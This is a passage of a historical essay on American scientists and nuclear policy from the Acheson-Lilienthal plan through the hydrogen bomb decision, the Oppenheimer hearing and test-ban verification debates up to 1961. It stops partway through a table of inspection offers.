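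Civilian custody of the weapons lasted less than a decade in practice. Under Truman, the AEC kept almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces took possession of nearly every weapon but still needed the president's authority to use one.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

Civilian control was the federation's first campaign, but the scientists cared more about international control, the aim Bohr and Franck had set during the war. In January 1946 Byrnes, now secretary of state, asked a committee led by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson appointed five consultants to do the detailed work. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. Three others came from business and industry, and the fifth, Oppenheimer, contributed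 most of the physics. In March the group produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police atomic plants if governments kept owning them. The same reactors and enrichment plants serve both peaceful and military purposes, so an inspector would have to judge how the owner intended to use the product. The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments. A new Atomic Development Authority, answerable to the United Nations, would run the uranium mines, the refining and separation plants, and the reactors that produced bomb material. Inspectors would then not need to judge intentions, because a government that operated such a plant would be breaking the agreement whatever it said the plant was for.

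National governments and private companies would keep the safer activities, such as running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was fissionable material mixed with other isotopes to make it unsuitable for bombs. In the chapter on the Authority's organisation, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants concede that the line between safe and dangerous activities would be hard to draw in the middle of the range, and that new discoveries would move it.

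They also admitted that the Authority could never defend its plants against the host country. They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among several nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have equivalent facilities on theirs. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as possible. The consultants estimated that a government that seized a plant would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war, and the seizure itself would be an unmistakable warning. The plan relied on that warning time and left the other powers to decide how to use it.

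As the chapter frankly acknowledges, other nations saw that as long as all the plants were in the United States, their only protection was American good intentions or a secret bomb project of their own.

Denaturing was a technical weakness in the plan. By 9 April, less than two weeks after the report's publication, the public had raised enough questions about denaturing for Groves to call a conference of Manhattan Project scientists. The Department of State announced the conference in a press release reproduced in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The worry turned out to be justified, at least for plutonium, since even plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be made to explode.

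The scheme's political weakness was its transition period. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants gradually, and the consultants expected full operation to take years. Until then, the Americans would still have the bombs, and the Soviet Union would have to let an international body take over its uranium.

### What Baruch changed and why Moscow refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch thought an agreement without penalties was worthless. The version he read out on 14 June 1946 promised swift and certain punishment for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to escape it. He also replaced international ownership of the mines with a vaguer "dominion" over uranium supplies. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing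 ones only when the control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons, then destroy their stocks within three months, and discuss control afterwards. Only the United States had any stocks, so the proposal amounted to American disarmament in exchange for a promise.

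The Soviet government had several reasons for rejecting Baruch's version. The veto was its main protection in the UN, where the United States could count on a majority. International officials would have surveyed Soviet uranium and entered industrial sites that the government kept secret from its own citizens. A majority friendly to Washington would also have helped to decide when the controls were good enough for the Americans to give up their bombs. In July, while the talks were under way, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which did little to ease Soviet suspicions. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks broke down after two more years.

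Baruch's critics have a good argument against his clause removing the veto over punishments. Punishing a great power for building bombs would have meant war, and no Security Council voting rule could have changed the other members' willingness to fight. The clause therefore did little to help enforce the plan, and it gave Gromyko a respectable reason to refuse. The original Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on early warning and did not need the clause.

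Even so, better drafting would probably not have produced an agreement. Without Baruch's changes, the plan still asked Stalin to admit foreign officials and surrender his uranium while the Americans kept their bombs for some years. He could remove the American advantage without letting anyone in by finishing his own bomb. A plan that began with American disarmament would have suited him better, but it would have had no chance in a Senate that was voting to punish atomic espionage with death. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, and that disagreement was present in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before Baruch changed it. A more generous American offer would still have tested Soviet intentions better and made a refusal more embarrassing.

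### One campaign won and one lost

Both of the scientists' campaigns succeeded with their own government, which adopted a civilian commission and a plan for international control. Oppenheimer had more say in the plan than any of the young lobbyists had in the commission. But Congress could pass a domestic law by itself, whereas an international authority required the consent of Stalin, whom American newspapers, women's clubs and trade unions could not pressure. Drueding calls international control the goal the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue.

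The first campaign also began with an easier task. The scientists only had to stop a bill, which the American system of government offers many ways to do, and allies in the White House were ready to draft the alternative. To achieve international control, they had to persuade two suspicious governments to build something that had never existed.

Their expertise was also less useful on international questions. They knew better than any senator how secrecy would affect a laboratory, and the government needed them to keep working in its laboratories. They could also say with authority how long it would take to make a bomb with a seized plant. But they had no special knowledge of Soviet politics, which would determine whether Stalin let inspectors in. The Princeton political scientist Edgar Furniss, reviewing a book on the Act soon afterwards, wrote that only an abrupt change in Russian policy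 would allow Americans to stop putting national security first.

### The federation's decline

The federation lost influence faster than it lost members. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*, and *Nuclear Protest Movements* puts its peak at about 3,000. But von Hippel judges that the scientists' influence on policy declined soon after the Act, as the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching. The volunteers who had made the Washington office effective had careers to start. The Act had removed the cause that brought them there, and the deadlock at the United Nations left them without another they could win.

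Anti-communism also did a great deal of damage, well before the loyalty investigations that followed the first Soviet test in 1949. In the summer of 1946 the movement's own public-education committee dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied any political motive, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it was trying to purge possible communist influence. From 1947 scientists who had been active in the movement had growing difficulty getting security clearances. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Condon, who had taught the Senate committee its physics, of associating with spies. Nobody ever proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

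The scientists became more careful. Members were told in internal memos to separate their political opinions from scientific fact, a distinction the movement had largely ignored in 1945. Briggle describes a shift from demanding a part in policy to defending scientists' civil liberties. Smith considers that defense a real service during the 1950s. By 1950 financial and political troubles had nearly shut down the wider movement. The federation gave up its permanent Washington headquarters in the late 1940s. It still had about thirty local chapters in the 1950s, but only two by 1970, and its 1969 budget was roughly $7,000.

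## The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949-54

While the federation struggled, a few senior scientists held a stronger position inside the government than any scientists before them. The Atomic Energy Act gave the AEC a General Advisory Committee of nine members appointed by the president. They chose Oppenheimer as chairman. The other members included Fermi, Harvard president Conant, and the physicists Isidor Rabi and Lee DuBridge. The committee knew the secret weapon designs, could question generals and diplomats, and reported directly to the AEC's five commissioners, only one of whom was a scientist. In October 1949 the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the "Super".

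### The pressure for a crash programme

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the scientists in this debate had already changed their minds, some more than once. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton recommended research on the hydrogen bomb in June 1945. That September the same four opposed it, writing that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with such a weapon. By 1947 Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant were again supporting work on it, at a slow pace, and very little got done. By Teller's count, three senior physicists spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

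The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended this calm. Lewis Strauss, a financier and reserve admiral who was one of the five commissioners, called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, a physicist in Lawrence's laboratory, told Senator McMahon that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Teller warned his colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

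Conant led the opposition to the hydrogen bomb and told Oppenheimer that the country would build it "over my dead body". Oppenheimer was less certain. He replied on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", although he feared that people would see it as the way to save the country. Nine days later he signed a statement saying that the United States should never produce it. He later said that Conant's firmness was the main reason he changed his mind.

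### The report of October 1949

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. In their report, they unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They did not oppose nuclear weapons as such, and in the same report they asked for more bomb material, atomic weapons for battlefield use, and work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more powerful.

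Their technical doubts were about the design at the time. A fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its atoms began to fuse. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the designers would almost certainly need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. Reactors would have to make the tritium, and would produce less plutonium as a result. Only a full explosion could show whether a model worked, and the AEC might need many such tests. The committee still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

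They also doubted that the Super was worth the resources it would take. DuBridge did the calculation in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy would destroy only a hundred times the area. Few targets are that large, and he thought thirty fission bombs could destroy any realistic one. Each Super would take the place of about eight fission bombs, half because of the material in its trigger and half because of lost reactor time. After allowing for the extra work, he concluded that the Super would destroy two or three times as much area for the same resources, which he did not consider a substantial improvement.

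The moral objection was to the hydrogen bomb's scale. An air force could aim a fission bomb at a military target, but a weapon that devastated hundreds of square miles was useful mainly against large cities. Its builders could also make it indefinitely larger by adding cheap deuterium. The committee wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had done.

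The members disagreed about what the government should promise, and attached two annexes. The six in the majority, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They argued that America's atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals if the Soviet Union built and used a Super, and that American restraint might set a limit on "the totality of war". Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would need no inspectors, because American instruments would very probably detect a Soviet test.

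Galison and Bernstein find gaps in both positions. Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States might need the Super if the Soviet Union had one, without explaining why. No one explained why the committee had accepted slow work on the Super for almost three years and then turned against it when the Soviet atomic test made others want to hurry. Fermi and Rabi's minority plan was still more practical, because it would have tested Soviet intentions and given Truman a way to change course if that test failed.

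### The case for the bomb

According to a Federation of American Scientists essay on Gilpin's book, he dated the scientists' first major schism to the hydrogen bomb debate. They had already quarrelled in 1945, though, over the May-Johnson bill, which Oppenheimer supported.

The supporters' main argument was that American restraint would not produce Soviet restraint. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wrote that the Soviet Union could build the bomb and that "a government of atheists" would not give it up on moral grounds. If the United States renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union might become the only country that had it. He thought the Super could destroy an army massed for an invasion as well as cities. He also had better information than the bomb's opponents about atmospheric contamination. The AEC had told Truman that about ten such explosions might dangerously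 pollute the atmosphere, but later studies put the number at many hundreds.

McMahon attacked the moral distinction between the Super and fission bombs, asking Truman how one Super that scorched a thousand square miles differed from 143 fission bombs that did the same. DuBridge answered that he could oppose the Super without defending the atomic bomb. If America's moral position was already bad, he wrote, "why not make it better rather than worse?"

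Teller argued that scientists should find out how nature works and leave the choice of weapons to the public and its representatives, although he had spent the autumn lobbying for the hydrogen bomb.

The commissioners voted three to two against the hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) set out their views for Truman. He opposed the bomb himself because he thought it would add nothing to American strength and would deepen the public's excessive faith in atomic weapons. The two sides were closer then than they later became. Strauss and Gordon Dean, who favoured the bomb, wanted the government first to approach Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction. Strauss left that step out of his own letter to Truman two weeks later.

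### Truman's decision

The advisers went home after their meeting, which Rabi later regretted, while Strauss, Lawrence and Teller kept lobbying Congress and the Pentagon. In November a senator let the secret slip on television, and Truman forbade officials and advising scientists to discuss the subject in public. Newspapers, unions and women's clubs had helped defeat the May-Johnson bill, but the Super's opponents could not tell such groups what they were opposing.

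Truman referred the question to a committee of three. Lilienthal was against the bomb and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, was for it, which left the choice to Dean Acheson, now secretary of state. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer but was not convinced. He asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm "by example". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, although their chairman, General Omar Bradley, had told the advisers in October that the weapon's chief value was psychological. On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting.

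Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations, his trust in Acheson and the mood in Congress. In a poll taken that week, 73 per cent favoured the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, which supports their view. But about half of respondents would have tried for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, so public debate might have helped Fermi and Rabi's proposal, though probably not that of the committee's majority.

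The day after the announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had attended a Los Alamos conference on the Super in 1946. In March 1950, fear of what he had passed on helped persuade Truman to order preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

### The Teller-Ulam design

For the next year the technical doubts looked justified. Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the fusion reaction would die out. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) left open whether any thermonuclear weapon was "feasible or economically sensible". Dean, by then chairman of the AEC, told Congress that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary ones. A panel under Oppenheimer advised that the weapon was unlikely within five years and that Los Alamos should concentrate on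 fission bombs.

In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a design that used X-rays from a fission bomb to compress the fuel to an extreme density, rather than relying on heating it as the old design had. This removed many of the obstacles. Oppenheimer supported the design when Teller presented it in June, and later called it "technically sweet". Bethe, who had refused to work on the Super in early 1950 and become a reluctant consultant after the Korean War began, now joined the effort.

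The 1949 report opposed the hydrogen bomb while predicting that it would probably work, so its case did not depend on technical failure. Over the next year, opponents relied mainly on calculations suggesting that the bomb would not work, which gave its supporters a clear problem to solve. The technical objection was sound at the time, but it became useless within a few months. The moral objections of 1949 applied with more force to a bomb that worked, yet hardly any of the scientists who had made them raised them again.

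The scientists' change of argument also made them look insincere. In February 1951, Strauss complained that men who had cited moral reasons were now citing scientific ones, and compared relying on them to putting a campaign under "a commander who did not want to fight". Their technical advice agreed with the best calculations available, but an official who knew their earlier views had some reason to wonder whether those views had influenced it.

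### The 1952 proposal for a test standstill

The last attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb came from a panel of consultants that Acheson had appointed to study disarmament. Its members were Oppenheimer, Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA and two former State Department officials. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested offering not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union would promise the same. Each side could check from outside the other's territory whether the promise was being kept. Bush presented the idea only as an illustration. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, disliked it because the United States had been insisting that inspection come first in any disarmament agreement, and this one would not include it.

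The panel developed the idea into a formal proposal to postpone the first American test, due that autumn. It argued that a hydrogen bomb could not be developed without testing, so a ban on tests would stop the weapon. A successful American test would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible, and its debris might show them how it worked. It added that the United States had more large cities to lose, and enough of a lead in fission bombs to risk waiting. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, replied that the Soviet Union would use the pause to catch up and then break its word.

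Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new secretary of defense, dismissed the plan in October, and Lovett even suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the plan. On 1 November the "Mike" test released 10.4 megatons and destroyed the Pacific island where it took place.

The standstill was a better proposal than the majority's in 1949, because each government would only have had to refrain from one act that the other could detect. When the proposal reached Washington, the panel had almost no allies left there. Truman had let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge on the General Advisory Committee run out that summer, after several pro-bomb scientists wrote to urge him not to reappoint Oppenheimer.

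Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory that Teller had campaigned for, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advisers had been basically correct and that the government had missed an opportunity. The Soviet Union did not explode a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after Mike, so the United States could probably have waited without much danger. It is much less likely that Stalin would have waited too. His scientists were already well advanced on a partly thermonuclear bomb, which they tested in August 1953. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

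### The hearing of 1954

Oppenheimer's opponents had been complaining to the FBI for some time. In 1952 Kenneth Pitzer, a Berkeley chemist, told its agents that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Teller told them he did not think so, but hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his advisory posts. Air Force leaders also distrusted Oppenheimer, who had helped write a secret study that favoured battlefield weapons over their big bombers.

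In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and in December the AEC, which Strauss had chaired since that summer, sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his communist friends and relatives, whom security officers had known about for years. He had also lied to those officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. The final charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and continued to oppose it after Truman's decision.

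A board of three heard the case between 12 April and 6 May 1954. Roger Robb, the AEC's counsel, cross-examined Oppenheimer and used against him the advice he had given in 1949, which the AEC had requested in confidence. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which Oppenheimer said that the committee had not meant its opposition to be unqualified and permanent. Robb read him the line from the annex he had signed, that "a super bomb should never be produced", and Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the whole programme, not just a crash one.

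All eight hostile witnesses had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but several other supporters, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, testified for Oppenheimer. Teller said that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". He also claimed that with Oppenheimer's support after the war, the country could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years sooner. Bethe had already argued that the 1951 design was a stroke of inspiration that extra staff could not have hurried, so Oppenheimer's defenders had to stress Teller's genius. Teller himself considered the design a natural result of earlier work.

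The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The AEC's commissioners upheld the decision by four to one on 29 June, the day before the clearance was due to expire. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, dissented. Strauss's majority opinion left out the hydrogen bomb and relied on Oppenheimer's associations and "defects" of character. His lie in 1943 legitimately counted against him, but the AEC had known of it when it cleared him in 1947, and his policy advice had since made him powerful enemies.

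The procedure was also unfair. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss, and the lawyers lacked clearance to read the secret documents that Robb used. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision on the grounds that the AEC had broken its own rules.

### The FBI and the scientists' movement

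Less famous scientists were also under suspicion. Von Hippel writes that after Fuchs confessed in 1950, the government closely watched nuclear scientists who favoured agreements with the Soviet Union, and the FBI's files on the Federation of American Scientists grew. The federation's decline, which he connects with this surveillance, had begun several years earlier. But the surveillance still gave anyone who needed a security clearance a good reason not to join.

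Strauss welcomed that sort of caution. He told the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, that the Fuchs case would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". Some of the FBI's information came from other scientists. Teller asked FBI agents not to circulate some of his remarks about Oppenheimer and Smyth, because he could not have kept working with the AEC if Smyth had heard of them. An adviser in those years could not be sure that a disagreement with a colleague over weapons would stay private.

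### Did the hearing silence scientists?

The hearing did not keep the most prominent scientists out of politics for long, though people often say it frightened scientists away. Rabi, Bethe and Robert Bacher, a former AEC commissioner, all testified for Oppenheimer, and all three joined the President's Science Advisory Committee when Eisenhower created it in 1957. Over the next few years, scientists who favoured arms control had more influence on a president than Oppenheimer had ever had on Truman.

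The hearing had a clearer effect on which scientists Eisenhower heard in the meantime. Greene, in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, concludes that Eisenhower strongly wanted a test ban but depended heavily on his science advisers. At first these were chiefly Strauss and Teller, who both opposed a ban. In May 1954, on the day the Oppenheimer hearing ended, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the world might go on thinking of Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" unless they sought a pause in testing. He gave up the idea on 23 June, on the advice of Strauss, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs. Eisenhower's government still had an adviser of the other school in Rabi, who now chaired the General Advisory Committee, but that committee reported to Strauss.

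The hearing also turned a dispute over policy into a personal feud. Many physicists shunned Teller, who became more dependent on his allies in the Air Force and at Livermore. In 1955 he published a conciliatory history of the hydrogen bomb that credited 51 scientists, but it did not end the feud.

The advisers who returned in 1957 were eminent men with secure university posts. Their return is little evidence of how the hearing affected junior physicists at weapons laboratories, who could lose their jobs along with their clearances. If the hearing led such people to keep their opinions to themselves, the archives would contain few signs of it.

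## Presidential science advisers and the test ban, 1957-63

While Strauss and Teller were advising Eisenhower in private, the public was growing concerned about fallout from nuclear tests. The Bravo bomb of 1954 had exploded with almost twice the yield its designers expected. A military study in Burr and Montford's collection found that fallout from such an explosion could make about 5,000 square miles, roughly the area of Connecticut, hazardous to human life.

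### Fallout and its critics

The public worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that the body handles much as it handles calcium. Rain washes strontium-90 onto pasture, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk take the strontium into their bones and teeth, where it stays radioactive for decades.

In May 1957 Linus Pauling drafted a petition with the biologist Barry Commoner and Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon's Senate committee. They wrote that any added radiation damaged human health all over the world, and called for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. When Pauling presented the petition to the United Nations in January 1958, it had more than 9,000 signatures from over forty countries.

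The two sides disagreed more about how to add up the harm than about the measurements. Teller and Albert Latter argued in 1958 that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous to a person as being an ounce overweight. Pauling multiplied a small risk by the world's population and got a great many deaths. Both could be right, because if harm rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe minimum, a risk of one in 100,000, which nobody would notice in ordinary life, kills 30,000 people in a world of three billion. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

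In St. Louis, Commoner and a group of local scientists and doctors asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The survey began in December 1958 and eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. Participants did not need a security clearance, and the AEC could not withhold the evidence. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published the first results in 1961. They showed strontium-90 rising in the teeth of children born as hydrogen-bomb testing began.

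Opposing the tests still carried some risk. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered Pauling to name the people who had helped him collect signatures. He refused, fearing for their careers, and the senators did not pursue the matter.

The pressure reached Eisenhower partly through diplomats. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) reports that in January 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States was being heavily criticized at the United Nations over fallout.

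### One source of technical advice

Eisenhower could not himself judge the technical claims against a pause in testing, and Greene argues that Strauss, Teller and their allies used their control of those claims to hold him back from a pause during his first term. At a White House meeting with Strauss and Lawrence, Teller told the president that halting the tests would be "a crime against humanity". Lawrence and Teller also promised him "clean" bombs, which would get more of their energy from fusion and so produce less fallout. Developing them would take years of further tests, so public alarm about fallout became a reason to continue testing. Eisenhower repeated the promise to reporters in June 1957.

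A rough test of Greene's argument came in late 1957, when Eisenhower got new science advisers. He still wanted a pause, and within a year he had stopped American tests. The advisers cannot take all the credit, because Soviet policy and Dulles's opinion, among other things, had also changed. But Dulles could say only that a halt would be good diplomacy, and someone with access to the secret data had to tell the president that it was militarily safe.

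In his farewell address of January 1961, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". The warning applies most obviously to his early advisers, but their replacements were also a small group working in secret.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later Eisenhower met the Science Advisory Committee, which Truman had set up in 1951 but never consulted. Its chairman, Rabi, had befriended Eisenhower when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University and Rabi taught there. Rabi told him that many of his policy questions had a strong scientific component and that he needed a science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that the adviser should have the support of a committee. Eisenhower appointed Killian on 7 November,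 and by 1 December the old committee had become the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), with direct access to Eisenhower.

Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) spent most of their time on subjects other than disarmament. A memorandum on the committee's first eighteen months lists far more work on missiles, rocket fuel, submarine detection and satellites (PSAC, 1959). This record probably helped them when they turned to disarmament, since nobody could easily accuse them of neglecting American defences.

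In January 1958 a PSAC panel asked for studies of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose by halting nuclear tests, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. Eisenhower approved, and Bethe chaired a working group with members from the AEC, the Defense Department, the CIA and PSAC. In its late March report, the group expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. It also concluded that monitoring stations, ground inspections and overflights could make cheating risky, except with small explosions.

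Bethe's group made no recommendation. In April PSAC met at an air base in Puerto Rico to discuss the group's report. With one member dissenting, it concluded that halting tests after that year's planned Hardtack series would preserve an American lead for at least several years, and that the country could not otherwise keep it.

PSAC told Eisenhower that stopping tests would leave America stronger, whereas Oppenheimer's committee had asked Truman in 1949 to give up a weapon partly on moral grounds. Eisenhower could use PSAC's argument against the Pentagon, but it depended on which country was ahead. After a large series of Soviet tests in 1961, Bethe said in a public lecture that a test ban was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue". Jacobson and Stein (1966) point out in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that Bethe could have claimed to be right all along, since he had warned in 1958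 that continued testing would only shrink the American lead.

### The Geneva experts

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed that scientists should first work out whether a ban could be monitored. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, a PSAC member, led the American delegation, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet one. Lawrence was an American delegate, not the leader as Burr and Montford state. He fell ill at the conference and died in August.

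The experts considered four ways of detecting a test: collecting radioactive debris from the air, listening for pressure waves, recording tremors in the ground and picking up radio signals. They agreed that a network of about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors.

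These gaps mattered later, but the agreement was enough for Eisenhower. Strauss, who had just left the AEC, met him on 20 August to object. The president answered that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Two days later he announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the others did. All three countries hurried through their last tests. Diplomats began negotiating in Geneva on 31 October, and testing soon stopped under an informal halt that lasted nearly three years.

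### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. If the first movement at some stations is a pull, seismologists can therefore rule out an explosion. They can also rule one out if the shock began deeper than anyone can drill. The first movement of a weak or distant shock is lost in the background trembling of the ground, so seismologists may detect the shock but be unable to tell what caused it.

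As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A country with 1,000 shocks a year of magnitude 4 or more would therefore have about 100 of magnitude 5 or more. If a treaty banned every explosion big enough to cause a magnitude 4 shock, but seismologists could tell earthquakes from explosions only at magnitude 5 or above, about 900 shocks a year would remain unexplained. If better instruments lowered that threshold to magnitude 4.3, about 500 would remain. A government that wanted to inspect one unexplained shock in five would ask for 180 visits a year in the first case and 100 in the second.

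Negotiators can also reduce the number of visits by banning fewer tests. If the treaty covers only explosions that cause shocks above magnitude 4.75, and seismologists still cannot recognise earthquakes below magnitude 5, about 78 shocks would be left unidentified, requiring about 16 visits. The drawback is that smaller tests become legal.

### The Hardtack data and the big hole

The last American tests before the halt, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions in Nevada. The Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests concluded from the seismic records that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. It also estimated that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had assumed. Killian arranged for a panel of senior seismologists to examine the data, and on 5 January 1959 PSAC published the less favorable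 findings. Dulles told Eisenhower that the Soviets would see the change as "a breach of faith". Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the new figures and insisted on the experts' original report.

The Soviets were right to challenge the earthquake count. Burr and Montford report that the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that the error went uncorrected for several years, although some of its own scientists had doubts. PSAC acted honestly in publishing evidence against its own case, but few outside seismologists could check the figures it relied on.

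Cavity muffling, which Latter had worked out at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research institute, was a worse problem for the ban. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. If the bomb goes off in a large enough hole, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and presses on them less. The rock then flexes and springs back without breaking, and the wave is much weaker. Calculations suggested that the signal might shrink by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton bomb look like a half-kiloton one.

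The physicist Robert Bacher told senior officials in July 1959 that hiding a ten-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, the volume of a sphere about 125 metres across. He put the cost at two to four million dollars and doubted that anyone would find the method practical, but said the theory behind it had survived severe scrutiny. Soviet scientists denied the American claims about the theory in the formal sessions but accepted them in private, according to Harold Brown, a weapons scientist advising the American delegation. An American test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 confirmed the effect, with the signal reduced by a factor of about 70.

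The chemist George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as science adviser that month, explained all this to Eisenhower on 23 July. He said the Soviet Union had about 1,715 shocks a year as large as a half-kiloton explosion, and that unless the United States inspected all of them, it had almost no chance of identifying a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible. Kistiakowsky supported a ban, and the president had told him before he became adviser that it was a priority. But his briefing used the inflated earthquake figures, so the advisers who had persuaded Eisenhower that a complete ban was possible now helped to change his mind.

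### From one hundred inspections to seven

Some officials thought the verification system did not have to be perfect. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, argued that a country that cheated only needed to face a reasonable risk of being caught. The two sides could then agree on a fixed number of inspections a year. Khrushchev liked this because it avoided a vote on each inspection, but he said the number need not be large. American officials had discussed a hundred at a meeting in June 1959.

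In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. It wanted to inspect a fifth of the unexplained shocks above that level, or about 20 a year. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold if both sides also stopped smaller tests while their scientists did joint research on detection. Eisenhower overruled the AEC and the Pentagon and agreed to a temporary halt. He and Khrushchev were to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris that May, but on 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

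PSAC also thought the government was badly organised to make arms control policy. It wanted a special office close to the president, because the work cut across the responsibilities of several departments. Herter preferred to keep the staff in the State Department, according to *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*. The government did not create a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until September 1961, under President Kennedy.

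The following table, compiled from Burr and Montford and from Jacobson and Stein, shows how the offers on yearly inspections in the Soviet Union changed.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
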